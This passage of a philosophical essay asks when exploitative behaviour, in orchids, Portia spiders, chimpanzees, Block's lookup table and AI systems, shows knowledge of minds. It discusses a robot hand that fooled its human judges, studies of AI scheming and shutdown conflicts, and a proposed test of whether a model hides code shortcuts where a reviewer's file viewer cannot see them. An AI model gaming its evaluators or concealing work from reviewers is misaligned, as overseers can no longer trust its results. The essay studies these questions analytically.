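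The trick was exploitation, because it would have earned nothing from judges who saw depth perfectly. The system may have needed very little information about the judges to learn it. Each comparison has two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit. Another simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. If the hand needed about as many, its judges gave the system at most about 900 bits, roughly the amount in 110 characters of text.

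### The orchid and the triviality objection

Some orchids deceive insects similarly. Almost all species of the Mediterranean genus *Ophrys* attract males by imitating the smell, look and feel of a female, according to *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*. A male that tries to mate with the flower picks up packets of pollen, which he delivers only if a second flower deceives him. This method succeeds far less often than offering nectar, according to *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*. The scent comes from glands that produce hundreds of compounds. According to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, males innately recognize the scent blend of their own species' females, and at close range the scent triggers a sexual response.

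Hardly anyone would say that the orchid knows what male bees find attractive, since it has no nervous system. Yet it has several features that might persuade us that a machine had such knowledge. It attracts only one or a few species, its deception works through three senses, and the responses of many generations of insects have shaped it.

The triviality objection is strongest here. If exploiting a victim's tendencies is enough for knowledge, then the orchid knows about bees, and a cake recipe knows about people if cooks have kept adjusting it based on which cakes their guests finish. Saying that a chatbot knows about people would then credit it with nothing more than the recipe has. We could exclude the orchid and the recipe by requiring a nervous system, but that would also exclude every computer program, whatever it could do.

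### Free-floating rationales

The flower smells as it does for a good reason. Males visit whatever smells like a female and carry pollen away. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why selection preserved a trait, but no organism needs to have thought of it. Neither the orchid nor the bee has thought of this one, and selection has no mind.

Dennett also classifies creatures by how they get their solutions to problems, and *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) applies this scheme to spiders. Darwinian creatures rely on solutions that natural selection produced, so the individual deserves no credit for finding them, even if they are clever. Skinnerian creatures find their own solutions by trial and error during their lives, and Popperian creatures work out a plan before they act. Real animals can fall between these types.

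Training, like natural selection, preserves behaviour because of its results. The hand's position had a rationale too, since it made the judges think the hand was grasping the object. The researchers could work out the rationale from the clips, but nothing in the policy had to represent it.

The hand's training also differed from the orchid's evolution. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in directions that it estimates will raise the score. Real insects did all the selecting of orchids, whereas a reward model scored the hand between human judgements. Unlike the orchid's evolution, the training system therefore contained something that predicted its judges' approval, even if the finished policy did not.

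A rationale need not remain free-floating. Human beings are also products of selection, and they can represent many of the reasons for what they do. So when selection or training has produced a behaviour, the system could behave that way without having the reason for it, but it may still have that reason.

### Portia's signals

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders. It often hunts web-building spiders on their own webs. These spiders see poorly and rely on vibrations in the silk. *Portia* plucks the silk with any of its eight legs and two palps (small limbs near the mouth), sometimes making vibrations like those of a trapped insect, and the web's owner comes to investigate. *Portia* catches spiders from about a tenth to twice its own size, including some that could eat it.

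Different spiders respond to different signals, and the same spider may respond differently when it is hungry. According to *Trial-and-Error Solving of a Confinement Problem* (2001), *Portia* has ready-made signals for certain common prey. Jackson and Wilcox presented evidence from observations and experiments in *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (1993) that *Portia* finds suitable signals for other prey by trial and error. It sends out many different signals until one draws a suitable response, then repeats that one. If the response doesn't come, it tries others.

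Cross and colleagues describe later experiments that tested whether this method extends beyond hunting. The experimenters put spiders on an island in a tray of water and decided at random whether leaping or swimming would get them off it. They made waves with a small scoop to carry a spider forward if it made the right choice and back to the island if it made the wrong one. Spiders from seven species that send deceptive signals on webs, two of them *Portia*, tended to repeat a choice that had worked and to switch after a failure. Two related species that are not known to use such signals showed no evidence of repeating or switching in this way.

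*Portia* can also solve some problems without trial and error. In another experiment, a spider looked out from a tower at two displays, one holding lures made from prey spiders and the other holding pieces of leaf. To reach the lures without getting wet, it had to climb down, walk directly away from them and find the start of the right walkway. By then the experimenters had emptied both displays. Each spider had one attempt and no training, yet 251 chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one.

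### Bennett's unity condition

Chemistry could in principle explain every movement an animal makes, and more precisely than talk of beliefs and desires can. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, observes that nobody today thinks any movement is beyond chemical explanation, and asks why we should then mention beliefs at all. We could say that we mention them only because we don't know the chemistry, or that the choice needs no justification, but the second answer would let us ascribe beliefs to anything. Bennett's own answer is that beliefs and desires bring together episodes that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected. They let us predict that an animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, even though running and digging have different physical causes.

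He makes this a condition for ascribing beliefs and desires. His example of something that fails the condition is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so it adds nothing to say that the animal wants food and thinks the movement will bring it some.

To justify saying this, we would need a variety of situations that are best described together as ones where the animal can do something to get food. Its movements would also have to vary and have nothing in common except that they get it food. If some smell or shape were present every time, that would be enough to explain the behaviour.

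So far, the condition fits only an animal that never makes mistakes. Bennett therefore introduces a *comparison set* for each episode, made up of situations in which the animal could get food and which resemble the actual one in relevant ways, given what the animal can perceive. Under the amended condition, the animal has to do something that would probably get it fed if the actual situation were in the set. The actual situation usually is in the set, but when it isn't, the animal can be wrong and we can still say what it was trying to do.

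The *Portia* detour experiment illustrates this. All 251 spiders that chose the correct walkway were going after a meal that was not there. But what they had seen from the tower resembled scenes with live prey, and their route would have been a good one in any of those scenes. We can therefore explain their choice by their aim of reaching prey, even though they failed to achieve it.

It may still be unclear what an animal is wrong about. Bennett considers an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally catches a piece of bark of the same size. It may think that each object it snaps at is a fly, or only that each is small and dark, in which case it is never mistaken. To decide between these, he would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it was probably trying to catch flies.

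### Thermostats and deceivers

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will warm it. Bennett grants that the thermostat fits the basic form of such an explanation, in which something does A because it wants G and thinks that A will bring about G. But the thermostat fails the unity condition, because a single mechanism links one kind of input to one kind of output. An ordinary vending machine doesn't fit even the basic form, since it does nothing to get coins. Bennett says that the justification for ascribing beliefs is a matter of degree, but that for some things there is none at all. It depends on how complex the behaviour is, regardless of whether an animal or an artefact produces it.

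The orchid is a weaker candidate for belief than the thermostat because it does not adjust its scent to the approaching insect, whereas a thermostat at least acts differently in warm and cold rooms. The scent is selective only in that some insects respond to it and others don't. The therapy chatbot, by contrast, changed its behaviour from one user to the next. "It gives off this mixture" is enough to describe how the orchid attracts males, so ascribing a belief to it is unwarranted. This conclusion doesn't require looking inside the flower or assuming that plants can't have beliefs. Ascribing a belief to the cake recipe is unwarranted for the same reason.

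The case for ascribing knowledge of psychology to the robot hand is slightly stronger if it found the right place for objects in different positions. But a geometric rule that doesn't mention judges, "keep the hand on the line between the camera and the object", would cover all those cases. Suppose instead that the hand responded to white lines appearing in the scene by pushing the object out of view, or closed its fingers on nothing when the judges could see only its back. With enough tactics like these, the best description would be that the hand does whatever will make the judges think it has grasped the object.

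Even then, we would have to check whether the policy changed tactics or further training changed the policy. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, for example, training on filtered data produced a policy that used discouragement instead of lies. The training process as a whole may satisfy the unity condition while the resulting policy does not.

The case for *Portia* is much stronger, although its signalling alone is less impressive than it looks. The rule "repeat a signal that works and change one that doesn't" explains the spider's trial and error, and a program that keeps a headline after a click and switches after a non-click follows the same kind of rule. But this rule cannot explain how *Portia* takes the right detour on its first attempt, or why it uses a ready-made signal on a familiar kind of prey. *Portia* also appears to stalk faster when wind shakes the web and makes its approach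 harder to detect. All these actions tend to bring the spider within reach of its prey.

We can therefore reasonably say that *Portia* wants to catch the other spider and has some beliefs about how to do so. It is less certain that these include beliefs about the victim's psychology. The detour shows that *Portia* keeps track of where its prey is, but it would need to do that even if the prey were a stone with food inside. Its signals and its use of the wind depend on what the other spider can perceive, but we can explain them by a belief about what the victim will do, without one about what the victim thinks. Bennett's condition also applies to the choice between these two kinds of belief, as when he asks whether a monkey's alarm call is meant to make its companions believe something or only to make them climb a tree.

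### How varied is varied enough?

Success with many different victims can have a simple cause. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) describes a predatory insect, a katydid, that attracts male cicadas by clicking at the right moments in their songs, as a receptive female would. It succeeds with many species, including some that it has never encountered. Marshall and Hill propose that it exploits general features that the songs share. If they are right, the katydid responds to one cue with one kind of reply, and the variety is mostly among its victims. An observer who judged its abilities by the number of species it deceives would then greatly overestimate them.

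Bennett sets no minimum amount of variety, but Dennett's way of counting bits could be used to look for one. Suppose that it takes 30 bits to describe a single trick, meaning a cue and the movement that follows it, and 300 bits to describe a spider's aim, along with what it can sense and do. Suppose also that the aim leaves eight suitable movements in each situation, so that specifying which one the spider makes adds 3 bits per trick. A list of *n* tricks then takes 30*n* bits, and a description in terms of the aim takes 300 + 3*n*, which is shorter once there are at least 12 tricks.

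The figures are invented, and writing the descriptions in a different language would change the threshold. They still show why belief does not begin at a fixed number of tricks. They also show that a large set of separate tricks would pass the test. If a spider had 500 rigid responses, one for each kind of prey, listing them would take 15,000 bits, but the description that mentions its aim would take only 1,800.

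Bennett accepts this consequence. On his account, all of an animal's links between stimulus and movement could be completely rigid, as long as it had evolved them because they got its ancestors food. He bets that no such animal exists. But if one did, a free-floating rationale might be all that united its tricks. Selection would have kept the 500 responses because each caught prey, and nothing in the spider would have to connect them. The unity condition excludes the orchid, but it can't distinguish a reason the system has from one that merely explains how it got its tricks.

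*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan, 2017) distinguishes flexible behaviour from a large repertoire of behaviours that are each performed rigidly. It counts behaviour as flexible only if experience during the animal's life can change the rules that govern it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by making a trick stop working. The spider with 500 tricks would go on using the same signal on the same kind of prey, while *Portia* would try another. The island experiment was a test of this sort, because the experimenters chose at random which method would fail.

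A simple system could still pass such a test. Mikhalevich and colleagues point out that simple mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour, and the headline program that switches after every non-click would also change its tactics. A system can also do better than a bundle without revising its rules. The spiders in the detour experiment had no chance to learn from their mistakes, but they found their way through an apparatus none of them had seen before. A bundle would need a separate trick for that layout and for every other layout an experimenter might build.

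### Luck and selection

Sexual deception in *Ophrys* orchids probably began by chance. The chemicals that attract males to these flowers often include alkenes, a type of hydrocarbon. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of the 20 related species they examined, and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* already produced these chemicals before sexual deception evolved. Selection could therefore favour the chemicals for attracting males only after a flower had happened to attract one. Its descendants then inherited a stronger or better mixture because the deception worked.

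Only the descendants have the scent because it deceives male bees. This changes how we explain the scent, but the later flowers know no more about bees than the first one did, and none of them changes what it does to suit the insect in front of it. The same is true of a robot hand that blocks the camera by accident and one that does so after training, if their policies are otherwise alike.

Dennett gives history a larger role, holding that we can't say what an animal believes without considering what evolution selected its behaviour for. Bennett replies that people ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution, and that the way an animal deals with its surroundings is usually enough to tell what it believes, as with the flies and the bark.

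Bennett does think history matters for prediction. Suppose an animal has obtained food by running, swimming and climbing, and would now have to dig for it. Its earlier successes give us reason to expect it to dig if it inherited its abilities because they got its ancestors food, or if it wants food and can learn from experience how to get it, but not if those successes were a coincidence. He concludes that ascriptions of belief rest on either evolution or learning.

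Being able to learn differs from having evolved because it is a fact about what an animal can do now, rather than about its past. Suppose a spider exactly like an adult *Portia* came into existence by chance. It would have no ancestors and no experience, yet it would vary its signals and repeat those that worked, so we could predict its behaviour as well as an ordinary *Portia*'s. If we said that ordinary *Portia* know something it doesn't, that difference would have no effect on what it did.

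A system's history therefore seems to be evidence about what the system can do rather than part of what makes it know something, though that evidence can be important. A robot hand that blocks the camera once may have done so by accident. If an inspector learns that the hand's training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, the inspector has reason to expect the hand to block the camera again, and to expect other tricks from other robots trained the same way, even if none of them has a belief about the people judging it.

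## Chimpanzees that take food a rival cannot see

*Portia* can lure another spider if it can predict what that spider will do, even if it has no idea what the spider perceives. Psychologists have tried to find out whether chimpanzees understand what their rivals perceive. When two chimpanzees compete for food, the dominant one usually takes whatever it can see. A subordinate can exploit this by going for food that the dominant can't see. The subordinate may know that its rival hasn't seen the food, which is a fact about the rival's mind, or it may know only that the rival will go somewhere else.

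### The food-competition experiments

Earlier laboratory tests had suggested that chimpanzees know little about seeing. When they begged for food from two people, they preferred someone who was facing them to someone whose back was turned. But if one of the two had a bucket over his head, they begged from either. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suggest that such tests are unnatural, because chimpanzees normally compete for food and seldom get it from a helpful partner. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.)

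Hare, Call and colleagues had therefore designed a competitive test, described in their 2000 paper *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that held two pieces of food. Both could look into it under their partly raised doors. In the main condition, one piece lay in the open and the other behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. In the comparison conditions, both pieces were in the open or both were behind barriers. They tested 27 pairs of chimpanzees, with four trials per pair in the main condition and two in each of the others.

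Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the visible one. They could have done this by watching where the dominant was heading and going the other way, so the researchers gave them a small head start, which forced them to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials the researchers also shut the dominant's door, so the subordinate couldn't watch its rival. Subordinates still preferred the hidden food.

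The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a rival saw earlier. An experimenter placed one piece of food behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side. The dominant either watched this or waited behind a closed door. In another condition, the dominant saw the food placed behind one bag, and the experimenters then moved it to the other while the dominant's door was shut. Subordinates got more of the food when their rivals had missed the hiding or the move. The reported statistics imply that in each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates did better and none did worse.

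In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced a dominant who had watched someone hide the food with one who hadn't, and the subordinates adjusted to the new rival. A third experiment offered two hidden pieces, only one of which the rival had seen someone hide. The subordinates showed no consistent choice, which the researchers attributed to the different kind of competition that two pieces create.

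### The same success without the same knowledge

Capuchin monkeys at first did as well as the chimpanzees. In *Do capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003) gave 11 capuchins a similar test with peanuts. When a dominant and a subordinate entered together, subordinates took 76.3% of the hidden peanuts and only 2.7% of the visible ones. But when subordinates had a head start, they no longer went to the hidden peanut first. They had probably been watching the dominant and avoiding the peanut it approached. Anyone who had only counted the peanuts taken would have credited the capuchins with the same knowledge as the chimpanzees.

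*Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) also disputes the chimpanzee result, based on eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. The experimenters recorded which piece of food a subordinate reached for before its dominant rival entered, and which piece it ended up with. In their version of the barrier test, subordinates were again more likely to end up with the hidden piece. But the subordinate reached first for the hidden food more often than for the visible food in only 4 of 19 pairs. It favoured the visible food in 8 pairs and neither in 7. Subordinates got the hidden piece mainly because the dominant had taken the other one.

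Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also considered a simpler explanation, that low-ranking chimpanzees learn to avoid food in the open and to feed near walls and other structures. They turned the barrier sideways so that it stood beside the food but hid nothing. Subordinates favoured the food beside it in 10 pairs and the food in the open in 4. When the barrier blocked the rival's view, the figures were 9 and 5. This seemed to count against the idea that chimpanzees consider what rivals see. But when the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 6 and 5 for the sideways barrier and 3 and 3 for the one that hid the food. They concluded that neither explanation had much support.

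These failures don't show that the original result was wrong. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli placed the food closer together than the original team had, because of an error in an early copy of the first paper. Their arena was also smaller, and in about a quarter of the main trials in the first barrier test, the subordinate reached for nothing before the rival came in. But they filmed their trials, while the original team had judged a subordinate's direction by eye and agreed on it afterwards. Krachun (2009) lists a later experiment in which subordinates again went for the hidden food. The layout of the space seems to matter, perhaps because it affects how fiercely the animals compete and which strategy works best.

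### The behaviour-reading objection

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn have raised an objection that would apply even if every replication had succeeded. A chimpanzee can observe cues such as where a rival's face points and what stands between the rival and the food, but not the rival's seeing itself. If it works out from these cues that the rival sees the food, and from this that the rival will take it, it could also have predicted the rival's behaviour directly from the cues.

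Let *x* stand for the cues. A chimpanzee that reads minds uses one rule, *f*, to get from the cues to what the rival sees, and another, *g*, to get from there to what the rival will do. Its prediction is *g*(*f*(*x*)). But there is always a single rule, *h*, that gives the same prediction for the same cues:

h(x) = g(f(x))

A chimpanzee that used *h* would take the same food on every trial without representing what anyone sees. Its rule might be that rivals go to food when nothing solid is between the food and their faces.

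More experiments of the same kind don't help, because each one changes the cues and checks the response. The head start excludes rules about where the rival is now moving, but not rules about where it was facing a moment ago. Explaining the 2001 experiments requires a rule with a memory, such as "a rival that was facing the food when someone hid it will go there". If the rival is replaced, the rule must also apply to each individual separately.

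Research on bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, faces the same difficulty. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, found that three bonobos pointed to hidden food sooner and more often when a human partner hadn't seen where it was. This is interesting because chimpanzees had usually failed cooperative tasks like this one. But the bonobos could have followed a rule to point whenever something had blocked the partner's view while the food was being hidden.

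The objection doesn't show that chimpanzees actually use such rules. An animal must either inherit a rule or learn it from experience. Tomasello and Call (2006) reply that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn the proposed rules. If the rules are learned, an experiment could test the objection by using a cue that the animal has had no chance to connect with how others behave.

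### Barriers known only from the inside

Povinelli and Vonk refined a test of this kind, called the goggles test. A chimpanzee tries on two visors of different colours. They look equally opaque from outside, but the wearer can see through one of them. The chimpanzee can then beg from either of two people, each wearing one of the visors. It has never watched anyone act while wearing them, so it cannot have learned a rule linking a colour to other people's behaviour and can rely only on what it could see when it wore each visor.

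Human infants pass a version of this test. As Karg (2015) describes, some infants tried on opaque blindfolds and others tried on trick blindfolds they could see through. The infants then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards an object, and those who had worn opaque blindfolds followed the adult's gaze less.

Karg tested chimpanzees with objects that they had experienced as either opaque or see-through, but that all looked opaque from where they sat during the test. This experience did not affect whether they followed a person's gaze, but when they competed with a person, they used it to judge what that person could see. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, used eye-tracking. Apes learned at close range that a barrier was either opaque or translucent, which looked the same from a distance either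 way. They then watched a video in which a person saw an object go under one of two boxes and went behind the barrier. The object was then moved and taken away. Only the apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked to the box where the person would mistakenly search.

A sceptic can still propose a rule by which a chimpanzee that could do nothing about objects beyond a barrier expects others to do nothing about them either. But this rule no longer links a rival's posture to its next move. To follow it, the chimpanzee must assign to the rival a condition it knows from its own case, and predict the rival's behaviour from that. If the condition also has the right effects elsewhere, following the rule differs little from knowing that the rival can't see.

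### One variable in place of many rules

The other main reply is that one internal state can replace many separate rules. Suppose a chimpanzee recognises six circumstances in which a rival can't see some food, such as a barrier, a turned back, darkness or a shut door, and can respond in five ways, for instance by taking the food, creeping closer or hiding a frightened expression. With a separate rule for each combination, it needs 6 × 5 = 30 rules. If all six circumstances feed into one internal state that guides all five responses, it needs only 6 + 5 = 11 links. The psychologist Andrew Whiten calls such a state an intervening variable.

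Chimpanzees use barriers in more than one way. In experiments that Hare (2006) reports, they hid their own approach to food from a human competitor. According to the Open University's *Chimpanzees’ understanding of perception and knowledge*, Call and Tomasello accept that rules might explain any one of the food-competition studies, but argue that the studies together are strong evidence of understanding. They also object that explanations by rules are patchy, with a new one for each result.

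The number of links also suggests an experiment. If a chimpanzee with a single internal state learns one new fact, such as that a certain kind of screen blocks the view, all five responses should adjust at once, whereas a chimpanzee with separate rules would have to learn each response separately. A simultaneous adjustment would be good evidence of a shared state, but it would not show what that state is about. It might be "the rival sees the food" or "there is a clear line from the rival's eyes to the food", which is a fact about geometry.

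Other results suggest that chimpanzees' ability is narrower than a general grasp of minds. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear*, extended the food competition to sound and got a negative result. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees know what others know but not what they believe, which is hard to reconcile with the later eye-tracking results. Apes may anticipate where a mistaken person will search but be unable to use this when they choose food. Chimpanzees therefore probably know something about what others see, but how far this knowledge extends is much less certain.

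### "There is a leopard" or "climb"

Bennett similarly asks whether a monkey that gives a leopard alarm wants its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby or merely to climb a tree. If they climb whenever it calls, their behaviour is consistent with either desire. His unity condition allows us to ascribe the more complex desire only if it unifies behaviour that the simpler one does not.

The evidence would have to include calls that are unlikely to make anyone climb. Suppose monkeys can use the information about a leopard in several ways. Those on the ground climb, those already in a tree stay there, and a mother some distance away fetches her infant. If the caller calls in all these situations, "it wants them to climb" covers only the first. In all of them, the caller can get its companions to act appropriately to the information that there is a leopard nearby. Bennett thinks that,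 without language, this is as near as we can get to wanting them to believe that there is one.

The two desires lead to opposite actions when a companion has clearly noticed the leopard but stays on the ground. A caller that wants the companion to climb has a reason to keep calling, but a caller that only wants to inform it does not. If the caller falls silent whenever its companions have already noticed the leopard, whether or not they climb, then the more complex description, that it wants to inform them, predicts its calls better.

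The same reasoning applies to exploitation. We have more reason to mention what a system's victims think if the system produces the same belief in them by different means and for different purposes, and stops when a victim already has it. Even then, behaviour alone supports "acts appropriately to the information" before it supports anything more specific about the victim's thoughts.

### What ape-language research teaches about AI

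*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises claims about AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. It compares research on scheming with a less successful episode in the study of apes, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach them language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But her trainers had no estimate of how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

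The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The animals may simply have kept signing until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. They argue that many rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and use words like "pretend" or "understand" without enough support. One report on chess-playing models, for example, counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might just have been bad moves. In other studies, a model receives conflicting instructions about whether to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict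 in an innocuous story, such as one about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, its behaviour is evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions, not of a wish to survive.

They don't rule out using mental terms or the possibility of scheming. They hold that a system deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and that researchers should establish both. They also accept that their comparison is limited in one respect, because AI models improve quickly and chimpanzees don't. Evidence from 2025 that a model lacked some ability would therefore be a poor guide to its successors' abilities.

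Their advice to prefer simpler explanations seems to conflict with Tomasello and Call, who find the mental explanation more plausible. The two views can be reconciled, because a single trick is simpler to explain by a rule, while many tricks may be simpler to explain by one internal state. Evidence that an exploitative policy understands people should therefore come from a wide range of behaviour, measured against a control, more than from a striking transcript. The chatbot that learned to target users by their favourite colour was a useful control, since it singled people out without any knowledge of psychology.

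A version of the goggles test could show whether a language model uses its own experience to work out what a reviewer can see. Suppose one copy of the model works with an invented file viewer and finds that it silently drops everything after line 1,000, while a second copy works with a viewer of the same name that shows whole files. Both copies then learn that a human reviewer will check their code with this viewer. Neither has ever received feedback from a reviewer who used it, so neither can have learned how such reviewers behave. If the first copy puts its shortcuts after line 1,000 much more often than the second does, it must have applied what it learned about its own view to the reviewer's. A model that can do this could also exploit reviewers in situations that its training never covered.

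## A lookup table that manipulates people

The file-viewer test examines only what a model does. A system could pass it and any other behavioural test if someone had stored the right response to every situation in advance. The imaginary spider with 500 rigid tricks was a small system of this kind. The philosopher Ned Block described a much larger one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

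In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine searches for conversations that match everything said so far, and picks again. The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956.

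Now suppose the list holds the most manipulative replies instead of sensible ones. For every possible conversation up to some length, it gives the reply most likely to get the user to reveal a password. Block's argument then becomes:

1. In every possible conversation up to that length, the table replies as an expert manipulator would.
2. The table doesn't understand people. It only matches the conversation so far with an entry and prints the reply stored there.
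3. If replying in these ways were enough for knowing human psychology, the table would know it.
4. Therefore, replying in these ways is not enough.

The first premise covers conversations that never take place, so Ryle's appeal to dispositions doesn't rule out the table, which would have replied differently if the user had said something else. The table also treats trusting users differently from suspicious ones, and its many tactics may have nothing in common except that they work, so it could even meet Bennett's unity condition.

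A behaviourist can challenge the second premise. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. For example, the machine can't discuss events that happened after its programmers finished the list. Block answers that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of the news, as Robinson Crusoe was. A con artist just back from a desert island would still understand people, so the table's ignorance of recent events doesn't seem to explain why it lacks that understanding.

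The second premise also implies less than it may seem to, because a system without understanding can still have a human model, if that means carrying usable information about how people respond. The table's replies carry a lot of this information, and the table uses some of it in every conversation. Block's argument gives us a reason not to say that the table knows psychology, but it does not show that people can safely talk to it.

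### The size of the table

Suppose a user can send any of 1,000 messages at each turn of a 20-turn conversation. There are then 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of messages, and each needs its own final reply. Replies to shorter sequences add about 0.1% to the total.

If each reply takes 1,000 bits, the table needs 10⁶³ bits. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it would fill a ball so large that light would take more than three weeks to travel from the edge to the centre. Yet a choice among 1,000 messages is tiny, equivalent to about ten bits, or two words of ordinary English. Block considers a more realistic case, with 100 sentences drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

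The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but denies that anyone could build it. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he takes 10²⁰⁰ bits as a very generous limit on what the universe can store. A memorising machine with that much storage would run out of replies after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he also allows for the time signals take to cross the machine, which shortens the longest conversation it could handle to about 27 seconds.

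Shieber concludes that a system's behaviour can reveal something about how it works inside. Suppose a judge tries 1,000 conversations drawn at random from all possible ones, and the system does well in more than three quarters. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 10²⁷. A system that can handle half of them, and is no larger than the universe, must produce its replies by a more compact method than looking them up.

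This works less well for manipulation, because a manipulator can choose the subject and keep people to it. A fraudster's telephone script that allows for five kinds of answer at each of six turns needs fewer than 20,000 entries. Someone still has to decide which kind of answer the victim has given, so part of the skill lies outside the script, but the script is physically possible. Block similarly suggests a conversation machine that combines a modest number of stored exchanges with tricks like ELIZA's.

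### Why an impossible machine matters

Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist criterion is meant as an account of what intelligence is, so it must hold even for systems that nobody could build. If someone defined a triangle as a shape with three equal sides, one imaginary triangle with unequal sides would refute the definition, even if nobody had ever drawn one.

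Dennett tried to save the criterion when he responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. He proposed that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system produces its replies. He also thought the condition was unclear. A version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail to meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

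Shieber's version of the condition is clearer because it limits storage and so rules out memorising. Like Dennett's, it concerns the inside of the system, but Shieber shows how someone outside could check it. He and Block can therefore both be right. In a universe like ours, enough sensible replies are excellent evidence that a system isn't just a table, even though intelligence doesn't consist in giving them. That evidence is all someone needs to judge whether an actual chatbot has memorised its tactics, but it doesn't explain what it would be for the chatbot to understand people.

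### The people who compiled the table

A natural response is that whoever wrote the table's entries does understand people. Block says much the same about his own machine. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

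This doesn't imply that the knowledge in every artefact belongs to its makers. Block distinguishes his machine from one whose makers give it general methods for learning and solving problems. The second machine's solutions would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if we owe it to our parents. By this standard, the trained adversary's tactics were its own, unlike those of the hand-written program in the choice-engineering contest.

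But the origin of the entries can't be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagines that his machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, with every reply in place. There would then be no programmers to credit, and the machine would be no more intelligent than before. He says it lacks sufficiently rich information processing. Similarly, a search program could fill the manipulative table by trying replies on simulated users. We might argue about whether the search program knew anything, but the finished table would work the same way whoever or whatever had filled it.

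Block admits that he can't say exactly what richness is, but he says it needn't be the same in every intelligent being, since Martians might think by very different methods and still be intelligent. So his argument doesn't commit us to Fodor's demand for an explicit representation of each belief. One can reject both that demand and the behaviourist criterion, and hold that some facts about the inside of a system matter even if it contains no sentences about people.

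### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that *fits* a rule and behaviour that is *guided* by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. It is guided by the rule only if the person knows the rule, can state it, and acts as they do partly because of it. A falling stone fits the law of gravity but isn't guided by it. Likewise, the manipulative table perfectly fits the rule "say whatever is most likely to persuade this person" without being guided by it.

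Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that unstated grammatical rules guide people's speech. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that Quine asked how we could tell which rules people follow when many different sets describe the same behaviour. If a machine wins at matching pennies by matching the player's choice, the rules "choose whatever is most likely to win" and "choose whatever the player is most likely to choose" prescribe the same move in every round, so no record of its moves could show which rule it follows.

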